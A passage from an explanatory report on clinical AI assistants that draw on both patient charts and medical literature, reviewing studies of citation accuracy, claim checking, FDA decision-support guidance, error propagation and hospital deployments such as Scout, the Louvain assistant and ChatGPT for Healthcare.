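A record-only system running inside the hospital avoids this exposure because it sends no outside queries. If the model runs on another company's servers, the hospital still sends that company the chart.

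A system can reduce the risk by searching for the rule without including the patient's details. A search for "apixaban dose reduction criteria in atrial fibrillation" will find the right section of the label without the woman's age, weight or creatinine, and the model can then apply the rule to her chart. This works less well for an unusual patient, because the details needed to find a study of someone similar are often the ones that could identify the patient. A hospital can also search a copy of the guidelines on its own servers, so no query leaves the hospital, but its staff must then replace each guideline when a new edition comes out.

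## Can an answer be checked against its sources?

Designers often respond to errors like these by linking each statement to its source, so that a clinician can open the source and decide whether to believe the statement. How much this check can establish depends on the source. If an answer about the 82-year-old woman on apixaban gives her weight as 64 kg and links to a nursing entry, the link shows only that somebody recorded that weight. In the earlier example, her actual weight was different.

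A link to a guideline or paper leaves more to check, because a working link shows only that the source exists. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates that from whether the source supports the specific claim and from whether it suits the user's situation.

| What the clinician needs to know | Link to the patient's record | Link to an outside source |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The link opens the entry | The link opens the document |
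| Does it support the statement? | Usually clear from one line or one note | The clinician has to find and read the right passage |
| Can she rely on it for this patient? | Only if the entry is correct and current, which may take a new measurement to establish | Only if the document is current and covers patients like this one |

Some statements, such as "no history of stroke" or a dose worked out from both the chart and the drug label, have no single source to link to.

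### How often cited sources support the answer

A model that writes references from memory can cite real papers that are unrelated to the claim. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt required a PubMed identifier, a paper's number in the main index of medical research, for every clinical claim. Of the 577 different identifiers Claude Opus 4.6 produced, 15.3% led to clinically relevant papers and 78.9% led to papers from unrelated fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse. A clinician who checks only that an identifier exists could therefore miss that the paper is about another disease.

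Retrieval mostly prevents citations to papers that don't exist, because the system cites documents it has found. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 49.34% of ChatGPT-5's citations on orthopaedic guidelines matched the PubMed record in every detail, with small typing differences counted as errors. Neither study tested whether the cited papers supported the answers.

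Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their software, SourceCheckup, compares each statement in an answer with the sources the answer cites. They ran it on seven models and 800 common medical questions, producing 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources didn't support. GPT-4o with web search was among the better systems, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its answers contained at least one such statement. If its answers were of similar length, then on average more than 60% of the statements in those faulty answers were unsupported. A reader who found one unsupported statement therefore had good reason to distrust the rest of that answer.

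These models are now old, but a September 2026 test found much the same problem in a far more widely used system. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google and collected the AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above the search results. They used an open classifier to compare each cited statement with the cited pages. It found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check. The classifier was stricter than people, so the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated the true share at 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

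Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against lists of points that physicians had written for each question. The share of supported statements was unrelated to the score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%. This may be because the model answers largely from its training and adds the citations afterwards, though the study can't establish this. Another possible explanation is that 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for missing content, which checking citations can't detect.

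### A trial of links to the record

An answer is easier to check against a chart than against the web because the software can identify exactly which note or result it used. Duke's Scout links each claim to the chart and displays the relevant text from each cited note. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested whether this saves time without making the work less accurate.

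Senior physicians in seven specialties designed tasks based on everyday work, such as preparing a cancer case for discussion, and chose ten patients' charts for each task. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the ordinary electronic record. The researchers randomly assigned whether each participant used Scout for the first five cases or the last five, and asked participants to verify Scout's output. The physician who designed the task then scored the work from 0 to 10 without knowing which tool the participant had used.

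With Scout, the average time per case (a geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very slow cases) fell 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03. Accuracy was 0.20 points higher (95% confidence interval from 0.20 lower to 0.61 higher). The interval rules out a loss of half a point, the largest the team had decided in advance to accept. Completeness rose by 0.84 points. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern from a pilot of linked summaries for heart failure patients, where doctors who relied on the summaries often reviewed charts faster and were no less accurate.

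This is good evidence for the tool as a whole but weaker evidence for the links. Nobody used Scout without the links, so the trial can't show how many errors they helped people catch. The shorter times are also consistent with participants opening only a few links. Participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, by 4.8 points out of 100, although the blinded scores were no worse. People may feel less sure of facts they didn't look up themselves, as Gao and colleagues suggest, and some of that doubt is probably useful.

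The team also ran an automated check based on the VeriFact method and reviewed its results by hand for five patients. The check flagged 17 of 187 claims as unsupported, but the chart supported 11 of the 17. Two of the other six were true but lacked a proper citation. The remaining four were errors, with causes that included symptoms listed under the wrong heading and old information that newer notes contradicted. A link to the old note wouldn't show that the information was outdated, as with the woman's weight.

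### Whether clinicians check, and what citations do to trust

There is little direct evidence on how often clinicians open citations. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they checked answers against their own knowledge or gut feeling, reread them, or asked the model more questions. Some also looked at the references, which gave them a sense of security. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* reports that physicians' satisfaction with answers didn't correlate with objective measures of citation quality.

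Whether an answer has any citations seems to affect readers' trust more than how many it has. In an experiment with non-clinicians, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that participants trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with randomly chosen citations less than answers with valid ones, so at least some of them noticed the difference.

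The most useful evidence on clinicians comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a system that retrieves passages from guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages it cited. The physician marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

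Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one cited passage that supported the answer, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise.

In 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a passage supported CORA's answer. A passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without containing the fact needed to establish it.

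These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which wrong answers came with convincing passages. A physician who already doubted their own answer may also have been quicker to see support for CORA's. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show that citations made wrong answers more persuasive. It does show that reading the source is an imperfect safeguard. These physicians had to consider every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and a busy doctor in a clinic will often do less.

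### Answering first and checking afterwards

Software can do some of this checking before the clinician sees the answer. Unlike ordinary RAG, a method often called verify-and-revise has the model write an answer before retrieving evidence. The system then searches for evidence on each claim and rewrites the claims that the evidence contradicts. An irrelevant passage can therefore affect only the claim under review. The method still depends on good sources, since a checker with an outdated guideline would reject correct new advice.

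Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, examined closely how this works and fails. They wrote 160 questions on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology, covering valve disease, atrial fibrillation, diseases of the heart muscle and prevention. Of these, 100 described a patient and 60 asked for facts. Their system worked as follows:

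1. GPT-5.4 answered in six or seven sentences from its training alone, with instructions to be specific and not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, split the answer into single claims and labelled each as a guideline fact or as specific to the patient.
3. For each guideline fact, a search retrieved five passages from the guidelines.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it, or didn't settle it.
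5. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, and the system checked the new answer, for up to three rounds of correction.

The researchers ran each of four search methods three times, which produced 1,920 final answers. They reviewed by hand all 606 claims that the checker had refuted on its first pass. They counted a claim as a true hallucination only if it contradicted the guideline, and a physician confirmed every such case.

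The main results look incompatible. The checker was wrong about half the time when it refuted a claim, it missed most of the known errors in any one run, and the rewriting created new errors. Yet only 1.7% of final answers contained a confirmed error. Each percentage counts something different:

| Result | What it measures | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 44.7–50.6% | Refuted claims that were true hallucinations | 141 to 157 refuted claims for each way of searching |
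| 35.6–41.2% | Known errors that a single run caught | 59 distinct errors, found by pooling all the runs |
| 35% | Remaining errors that the rewriting introduced | 49 genuine errors among claims still refuted at the end |
| 1.7% | Final answers with at least one of those 49 errors | 1,920 answers |
| 3.2% | Accepted claims that were probably wrong | 14,274 accepted claims |

The 606 refuted claims were spread over 1,920 answers, so at least two-thirds of the answers had none. Of these claims, 284 were true hallucinations, and the checker had wrongly refuted 235. Another 50 were correct according to a different source, and 37 followed another edition of the guideline.

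Mistakenly rejecting a correct claim usually did no harm, because the rewritten claim was still correct, though sometimes vaguer. Of the 75 distinct claims the checker rejected by mistake, 15 became errors after rewriting. Rewriting fully corrected 38 of the 59 known errors and softened another eight into more defensible claims.

Of the 49 genuine errors left among the refuted claims, 26 were original hallucinations that the system had failed to fix and 17 (35%) came from the rewriting. That share is large because most of the original errors were gone, but the rewriting added fewer than one new error per hundred answers.

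The low catch rate is partly due to how the researchers counted errors. They pooled the errors found across all runs, but each run appears to have started from a newly written answer, so some of the 59 errors probably weren't present in a given run. The checker's verdicts can also vary between runs. Three runs with the same search method together caught 71% to 80% of the errors.

The 1.7% covers only claims that the checker still refuted at the end, so it leaves out any errors the checker accepted. To estimate how many of those there were, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. Adjusted for how the team had chosen the sample, the estimated error rate was 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That would be about 450 errors among all the accepted claims, or nearly one for every four answers. The five errors the physician found were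 all small deviations, such as a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170, but even these can change a treatment when they affect a threshold.

Masimov and colleagues describe the overall improvement as roughly tenfold, from 284 hallucinated claims to 32 answers with an error, but this mixes claims with answers. Counting claims both times gives a fall from 284 to 49, which is closer to sixfold. Neither comparison includes the errors that the checker accepted. The study also didn't test a version that retrieved the guidelines first, so it can't show which order works better.

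Checking the claims with a second model helped locate the hidden errors. GPT-5.4 reviewed 300 of the accepted claims and disputed 11. Three of those 11 were wrong, compared with two of the 89 undisputed claims that the physician reviewed. A hospital with little expert time could start by checking the claims on which two models disagree.

### Claims about the patient

The cardiology system marked all claims about individual patients as unverifiable, because a guideline contains nothing about them. This was sensible, since a checker might otherwise have rejected a patient's correct weight for not appearing in the guideline. But the published error rates therefore cover only the general medical content of the answers, although most of the questions described a patient. For the woman on apixaban, such a system would check the rule about two of three criteria but let through a statement that she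 meets only one.

Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, partly closed this gap by letting the checker use the question as a source alongside the guidelines. The checker could then confirm that an answer repeated the patient's details correctly, but it couldn't detect details that were already wrong in the question.

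Their system also retrieved passages before writing the first answer, so it combined both orders. On 40 real cases from a tumor board, a meeting where specialists from different fields discuss cancer patients, checking improved half of the answers and made 7.5% worse. On three sets of prepared questions, it improved 7.7% to 20% of the answers and made up to 8% worse. The checker caught 46% to 78% of the false claims. Of the claims it marked as false, 66% to 100% were false, a much higher share than in the cardiology study. The studies used different models, instructions and guidelines, so a hospital would have to measure these rates for its own system.

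A model can also improve a draft without checking each claim against sources. On a separate test of guideline knowledge, Vladika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score rose by 2.9 points when it criticised and revised its own answers, compared with 1.1 points with claim-by-claim checking against the guidelines. Smaller open models gained more from the checking. Claim-by-claim checking also used about ten times as many tokens as writing the initial answer, but for every model it gives clinicians a passage to read beside each claim.

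### The legal condition in the United States

American law gives developers a strong reason to make answers checkable. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so avoids the rules for devices, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, and it must work with medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as guidelines. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional. Its purpose must also include letting that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

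FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the fourth condition in other ways. It says the software or its labelling should identify the software's sources in a form available to the clinician, for example a guideline with its date or version. The software or labelling should also name the patient information used and point out values that are missing, corrupted or unexpected. FDA considers it helpful to show how the patient's details match a guideline's criteria, and advises putting the most important information first so that the clinician isn't overwhelmed.

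One of its examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure, meets the fourth condition partly because it names the guidelines, shows how the patient fits their criteria and reports missing data. Another example, software that ranks treatments for depression using clinical studies, fails because it doesn't give the clinician the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. On that reading, a link to an abstract may not be enough when a recommendation depends on the whole paper.

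The guidance has different consequences for each design:

- **Record-only:** A summary with dated links to the chart shows its basis clearly, and FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can stay outside the device rules. The difficulty starts if the model recommends a treatment. The medical rule then comes from its training, and the chart links don't show it.
- **Trained-in knowledge alone:** The clinician can review the patient's details but has no document showing where the recommendation came from. This design seems least likely to meet the fourth condition.
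- **Literature-only:** The system can name the guideline and its version, but it can't show how an individual patient fits the criteria unless the clinician supplies the details.
- **Combined:** The system can show the patient's facts, the rule and how they match, which is close to FDA's kidney failure example. It also has the most to disclose, including any value it needed and couldn't find.
- **Answer first, check afterwards:** The cited passage is evidence found after the model had already answered. Whether that counts as the "basis" of the recommendation is open to argument, although the clinician can still judge the recommendation against it.

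Some software is a device even if it cites its sources. Software that gives a specific treatment directive fails the third condition, although FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That exception could apply to an answer like "2.5 mg twice daily". Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition even if its links are good, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review them. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Software that makes recommendations to patients instead of professionals is also a device under the law, though FDA has separate policies of not enforcing the device rules for some of it.

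The legal test is whether the software is meant to make review possible, but a clinician may not do that review well. Hussain (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed physicians information about the quality of a model that predicted outcomes in a blood cancer. After reading it, they rated the model as more reliable, but most couldn't describe how it had been validated. FDA acknowledges that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions and notes that some developers may need to test with users whether their software meets the fourth condition. A useful test would include wrong answers with plausible citations, since those were the ones that misled physicians using CORA.

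## What changes when a system uses both the record and outside sources?

A combined system can apply a published rule to one patient and link to both the rule and the patient's details. Companies that started with medical literature are now connecting their products to patient records. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, December 2026) reports that OpenEvidence was offering free deployments across whole health systems. *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) adds that the product works with any electronic record.

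Answering from both the record and outside sources takes more steps than summarizing the record or searching the literature, and a mistake in an early step can end up in the answer the doctor reads, alongside plausible links.

### From the chart to an answer

The question about the 82-year-old woman's apixaban dose shows the steps:

1. The system extracts the facts that seem relevant from her chart, with the date and location of each. She is 82, has atrial fibrillation and takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily.
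2. It writes a search query from the drug and the diagnosis, leaving out details that could identify her.
3. The search returns the label's paragraph on atrial fibrillation, with the three criteria for a lower dose.
4. The system tests whether the rule fits her. It confirms that the paragraph covers her condition, then marks each criterion as met, not met or unknown. Weight and creatinine are still unknown, so it goes back to the chart for them.
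5. The model writes the answer, keeping the chart facts apart from the rule.

Much of the benefit of using the record and outside sources together comes from returning to the chart in step 4. Once the system has the drug's label, it can search the chart for her weight, which a search for the drug's name could miss. A system that extracts facts from the chart only once, before looking up the rule, can't do this second search.

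Models are already good at simple extraction. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected a model to the live database of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo and gave it six tasks from the hospital's infection control team. It consistently chose the right database tools and was nearly perfect on four tasks, but did worse on the two more complex ones. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, described earlier, found clinically significant errors even though several models were accurate overall, and recommends using such systems only to support clinicians.

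Ordinary software can do some of the work in step 4. *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators* (Kumar, Seifi and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that passes a patient's numbers to tested calculator programs and retrieves descriptions of those programs. On clinical calculations written in full sentences, it was right 86.4% of the time, against 61.8% for an unassisted model. With medical shorthand, the figures were 79.2% and 62.0%. Calculation errors fell from 16.8% to zero with full sentences, so the chatbot's remaining wrong answers had other causes. Even a calculator that works correctly will give a wrong result if the model enters an outdated weight for the patient.

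Step 5 matters because the two kinds of evidence go wrong in different ways. An answer such as "At 58 kg she needs 2.5 mg twice daily", followed by two links, doesn't show which link supports which claim. A clearer answer would list her age, weight, creatinine and diagnosis with their dates, then give the label's rule and its revision date, and then conclude that she meets two of the three criteria. A doctor who knows she has gained weight since the last measurement can then correct her weight and work out the dose again.

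### How an early mistake spreads

Suppose a 70-year-old man's problem list has included asthma since 2009. In 2022 a specialist repeated his lung function tests and changed the diagnosis to COPD, a lung disease usually caused by smoking, but nobody updated the list. His doctor asks the system which inhaler he should use.

The system extracts "asthma" and searches for asthma treatment. The search returns the current asthma guideline, which recommends an inhaled steroid. To check that the guideline fits the patient, the system compares it with the extracted diagnosis, and the two match. But the patient has COPD, for which doctors usually start with drugs that open the airways. They reserve inhaled steroids for certain COPD patients because the steroids raise the risk of pneumonia. The answer is wrong for him, even though the chart link opens a real entry and the guideline link opens a current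 guideline that supports the advice.

A better test of whether the guideline fits the patient would search the full record for evidence against the diagnosis, such as the specialist's letter. Checking the guideline against only the facts already extracted would repeat the original mistake.

A flawed rule can also cause the system to overlook facts about the patient. If the search returns an old guideline that doesn't mention kidney function, nothing prompts the system to look for the patient's creatinine, and the answer won't list it as missing.

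A step can also fail without returning anything. Yeh and colleagues report that in May 2026 Duke's team found a rare fault in Scout, in which a search component could fail partway through a task and leave the model without evidence when it wrote the answer. The software had checked for evidence only once, earlier in the process, so the team moved the check to just before the final answer.

A combined system would need a separate check for each source. If the literature search fails but the chart search succeeds, a check for evidence of any kind will still pass. The model may then supply the medical rule from its training rather than from a retrieved source, in an answer with many valid links to the chart.

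### How the errors add up

Suppose a system gets the patient's facts right in 85% of cases and the rule right in 90% (both figures are invented). If the errors are independent, it gets both right in 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of cases.

| Patient facts right | Rule right | Both right |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 76.5% |
| 85% | 98% | 83.3% |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| 95% | 98% | 93.1% |

Raising the rule's accuracy to 98% removes four-fifths of the rule errors, but the system still has the wrong facts in 15% of cases, so even perfect guidelines would leave its accuracy at 85%. Raising the accuracy of the facts to 95% helps more here. A hospital that buys better literature for a system with weak chart extraction is therefore likely to be disappointed.

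The errors often won't be independent, as the asthma example shows. If a hospital knows only the two overall rates, the share with both right could be anywhere from 75%, if the errors never fall on the same case, to 85%, if every case with a wrong rule also has wrong facts. The hospital can avoid this uncertainty by measuring the second rate only on cases where the facts were right:

P(both right) = P(facts right) × P(rule right, given that the facts are right)

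This holds whether or not the errors are related. It also suggests that reviewers could test a system by checking the extracted facts first, then checking the rule only in cases where those facts are correct.

Even with the right patient fact and the right rule, the model can still apply the rule incorrectly. If it applies the rule correctly 90% of the time, all three steps are right in 68.9% of cases, down from 76.5% for the first two. Some of the remaining answers will still be right by luck. For example, if the system uses 55 kg as the woman's weight when she weighs 58, the dose is the same. A test that scores only final answers would miss that error.

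### The Louvain assistant

The most fully described combined system in use is at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the two ways it supplies information to the model. Passive injection includes a fixed set of information in the model's input for every question. Active injection retrieves more when a question seems to need it, and either the model or the user can trigger it.

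The fixed set includes today's date, the clinician's role, and the patient's age, allergies, chronic conditions, medications and immunisations. Each clinical item comes with the date it was recorded, so that the model's answer can account for information that may be out of date. The software also adds up to 20 of the hospital's own notes and reports, within a limit of 50,000 characters. It can also take the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports from Brussels' regional network.

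These limits are tight, since fifty thousand characters is roughly 12,500 tokens and most queries in Stanford's ChatEHR involved more than 120,000 tokens. The designers chose recent outside documents because they assumed that discharge letters contain the history a clinician needs. If a serious drug reaction appears only in an old letter, the model will never receive it.

For outside sources, the hospital keeps a local copy of selected research literature from PubMed. The model writes a keyword query and uses the result titles to pick three documents to read. It can rewrite the query if the results are poor. A separate search covers the hospital's own procedures, though the software doesn't extract their images and tables. Clinicians can switch sources on and off, and each answer lists the documents used. The model, Qwen3-235B, runs on the hospital's own server, so patient data stay inside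 its network.

Twenty-eight senior physicians from nine specialties tried the assistant for a month and held 482 conversations with it. For most of that time, the assistant had access only to the hospital's own clinical documents. The team didn't switch on the complete system until the last week, so the pilot provides little evidence about combining the patient's chart with medical literature.

Some of the feedback still shows that a model can find the facts in a patient's record but get a medical rule wrong. Geriatricians asked for the items needed to calculate HEMORR2HAGES, a bleeding-risk score. The model found the patient's data but misunderstood parts of the score. One physician agreed with its conclusion that the patient needed an anticoagulant and close monitoring, but corrected several of the score's components. A test of the conclusion alone would have missed those errors. A retrieved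 copy of the score's definition might have prevented them, and would have given the physician something to check.

In another case, the assistant suggested a bone density test before long-term hormone therapy for breast cancer. The physician pointed out that this patient was taking tamoxifen, which, unlike other hormone therapies, strengthens the bones. Advice that was sound for most drugs of that kind was therefore wrong for her. The published feedback doesn't show whether the advice came from a document or from the model's training, but testing whether it fits the patient should catch the error in either case.

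The physician gave that answer a positive rating. Another physician also gave a positive rating but complained that the assistant had failed to report a surgical procedure accurately. A positive rating therefore doesn't mean the answer was free of mistakes. Users rated only 47 of the 815 responses in the pilot, 25 positively and 22 negatively.

The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, and a little over half of them used it at least weekly. They rated fewer than 1% of responses, leaving 190 ratings. The usage figures show that clinicians found the tool worth returning to, but they don't measure how often it missed a fact. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time saved or clinical outcomes, and their results don't separate answers that used literature from those that used only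 the record.

### Two commercial systems

In September 2026 OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare to Epic, a widely used electronic record, and to nine public data sources. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) lists PubMed, the drug label database DailyMed and Medicare coverage policies among these sources. Only organisations can connect patients' charts, so individual clinicians get a version that can use the public sources but not the record. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes the chart connection as read-only, so a wrong answer can't lead to an order or a change in the record unless a person acts on it.

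Physicians gave 4,363 ratings to answers that used the chart, across 27 kinds of task, and 99.1% were "safe", which leaves about 40 that were not. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) gives a breakdown that the company's announcement leaves out. Medication history and safety review had the lowest share of safe answers, 97.9% of 284 tasks, or about six unsafe answers. With so few, chance could explain much of the gap. A weakness there is still plausible, because a medication review needs both an accurate list from the chart and sound knowledge of what each drug can do.

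A separate evaluation covered five of the nine public sources. The share of answers rated "good" or better for accuracy ranged from 93.2% for Medicare coverage policies to 98.6% for DailyMed. Multiplying these figures by the safety rates wouldn't give a valid estimate of how well the combination works, because an answer can be safe without being accurate. Some of the 27 chart tasks, such as calculating risk scores, also need a medical rule, but OpenAI doesn't report a separate result for answers that had to combine a chart with a public source.

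The announcement also doesn't define "safe" or specify whether the physicians compared each answer with the full chart. A rater who sees only the answer and its supporting excerpts can't notice that the answer omits an allergy recorded elsewhere in the chart. The ratings cover only the text of the answers, not what clinicians did next or what happened to patients.

Elsevier, the medical publisher, is testing a version of its reference tool ClinicalKey AI that can read the chart. Claudine Lott, a physician executive at the company, told a conference in November 2026 that about 56 clinicians at four sites had submitted more than 1,500 evaluations, almost 98% of which rated the tool highly for usefulness. The clinicians also rated correctness and trust, but Lott gave a figure only for usefulness, according to Health Data Management's *Elsevier reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches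 charts* (2026).

The evaluations average about 27 per clinician, so a few enthusiasts could have supplied a large share. Clinicians may also have rated an answer highly because it was quick and clear, even if it relied on an old medication list. As Health Data Management points out, the figures don't show how often the tool missed relevant information, whether clinicians acted on its answers or whether patients did better. Elsevier's claim of more than 1,200 hospital sites refers to the ordinary product, not the version with chart access.

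Patients' reactions have a similar limit. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) describes MedEduChat, which explains prostate cancer to patients by combining their records with concepts from US cancer guidelines. In a study with 15 patients, it scored about 84 out of 100 for usability, and the patients' confidence in managing their health rose significantly. Incomplete records were among the problems, and an explanation based on one could raise a patient's confidence as much as a correct explanation.

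### Which questions need both sources?

Usage records show what clinicians ask when they have only the patient's record or only outside sources. The largest study, published by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues in *JAMA* in October 2026, covered 952,008 US clinicians. They sent about 271 million questions to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* puts clinical decision making at 51.9% of questions and diagnosis at 13.9%. Treatment made up 33.1% of physicians' questions, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the study.

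The table shows these results alongside those from two hospital tools. The studies sorted questions differently, so only the broad pattern is comparable.

| Tool | What it was built to search | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | Medical literature | Clinical decisions 51.9% |
| ChatEHR | The patient's chart | Questions 42.3%, summaries 30.6% |
| Louvain assistant | Both | Finding specific information 36.8%, summaries 26.5%, writing notes 20.7%, decision support 11.0% |

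Clinicians ask a tool for what they expect it to have, so these figures partly reflect the products. For example, someone who wants the date of a patient's last scan won't ask OpenEvidence. The Louvain figures are the most informative about a combined system, and they suggest that most of such a system's work needs only the chart. The decision support category, at 11.0%, seems most likely to need both sources, although "specific information" may include some questions about guidelines.

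Treatment questions on OpenEvidence are also strong candidates for combining the record with outside sources, because the right treatment often depends on the patient's kidney function, other drugs or past reactions. Clinicians on the MedArena platform typed such details into their treatment questions, which suggests they knew a general answer wouldn't be enough. A connected chart would supply details they forgot or didn't know. But the *JAMA* study sorted questions by purpose and topic, not by whether they needed facts about a patient, so it can't show how many would benefit from access to the chart.

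Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the clinician's own field. The share was highest in emergency medicine, where doctors treat every kind of illness. A doctor working outside her field is less likely to know the rule and may also miss why it doesn't fit her patient. In an editorial published with the study, *JAMA*'s editors warned that an answer can cite a reference and still misinterpret it or misapply it to the patient, according to *OpenEvidence*. The study didn't measure the answers' accuracy or their effect on patients. Three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company.

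Scout uses only the chart, but its usage records show that users also need it to apply rules. Registered nurses asked it to evaluate or derive something in 43.4% of their tasks, compared with 14.7% across all users. In tasks about quality, safety or compliance, the share was 83.8%. To decide whether a patient's care met a standard, the model needs the standard as well as the chart.

A system doesn't necessarily need to search for the standard, because a saved prompt can contain the criteria. Scout's users can save a prompt and reuse it for other patients, and such prompts accounted for 37.0% of the quality and safety tasks. For a question that comes up every day, this is arguably better than retrieval, because an expert can check the wording once and no search can return the wrong passage. But someone must update the prompt when the standard changes. Users had run 752 saved prompts by August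 2026, and only two had approval for use across the health system.

### Searching every time or only when needed

Searching the literature for every question can distract the model when the chart alone is enough, but searching only for some questions can miss a rule needed for the answer.

Whether a system should search for every question or only for some depends on the mix of questions, as these invented rates illustrate. Suppose unnecessary passages cause errors in 3% of the answers that need no outside source. A selective system avoids those errors but fails to search for 20% of the questions that do need one. The model still answers two-thirds of those correctly from its training and gets the rest wrong.

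| Questions per 100 that need an outside source | Extra errors if it always searches | Extra errors if it searches selectively |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 31 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

At these rates, selective searching suits a tool used mainly to read charts, like the Louvain assistant, and constant searching suits one used mainly for treatment questions. But a missed search may be a more serious error than a stray passage, because it could leave an answer based on an old dosing rule, while a stray passage might add an irrelevant sentence to a summary. A hospital could reasonably accept more stray passages to avoid a few missed searches.

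The Louvain assistant leaves the model and the clinician to decide whether to search outside sources, and either may rely on an old rule without realising it has changed. The wording of the question may not make the need for a search obvious either. "Any problems with her medications?" requires a drug reference as well as the chart, although the similar request "Summarise her medications" requires only the chart. A fixed trigger would be more dependable for the riskiest cases. For example, the software could require a search of the drug label whenever a draft answer recommends or confirms a dose, however the doctor worded the question.

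Designers also have to choose how much of the chart to search. Between May and July 2026, Duke's team replaced Scout's option to search a patient's entire history with a two-year window. The median cost per task was $1.51 for searching the entire history and $0.13 for searching the past 30 days. Two years is enough for most questions about recent care, but some rules depend on a stroke or drug reaction from much longer ago. A combined system could use the retrieved rule to decide how far back to look, searching the last few months for a creatinine result and the whole record for an allergy.
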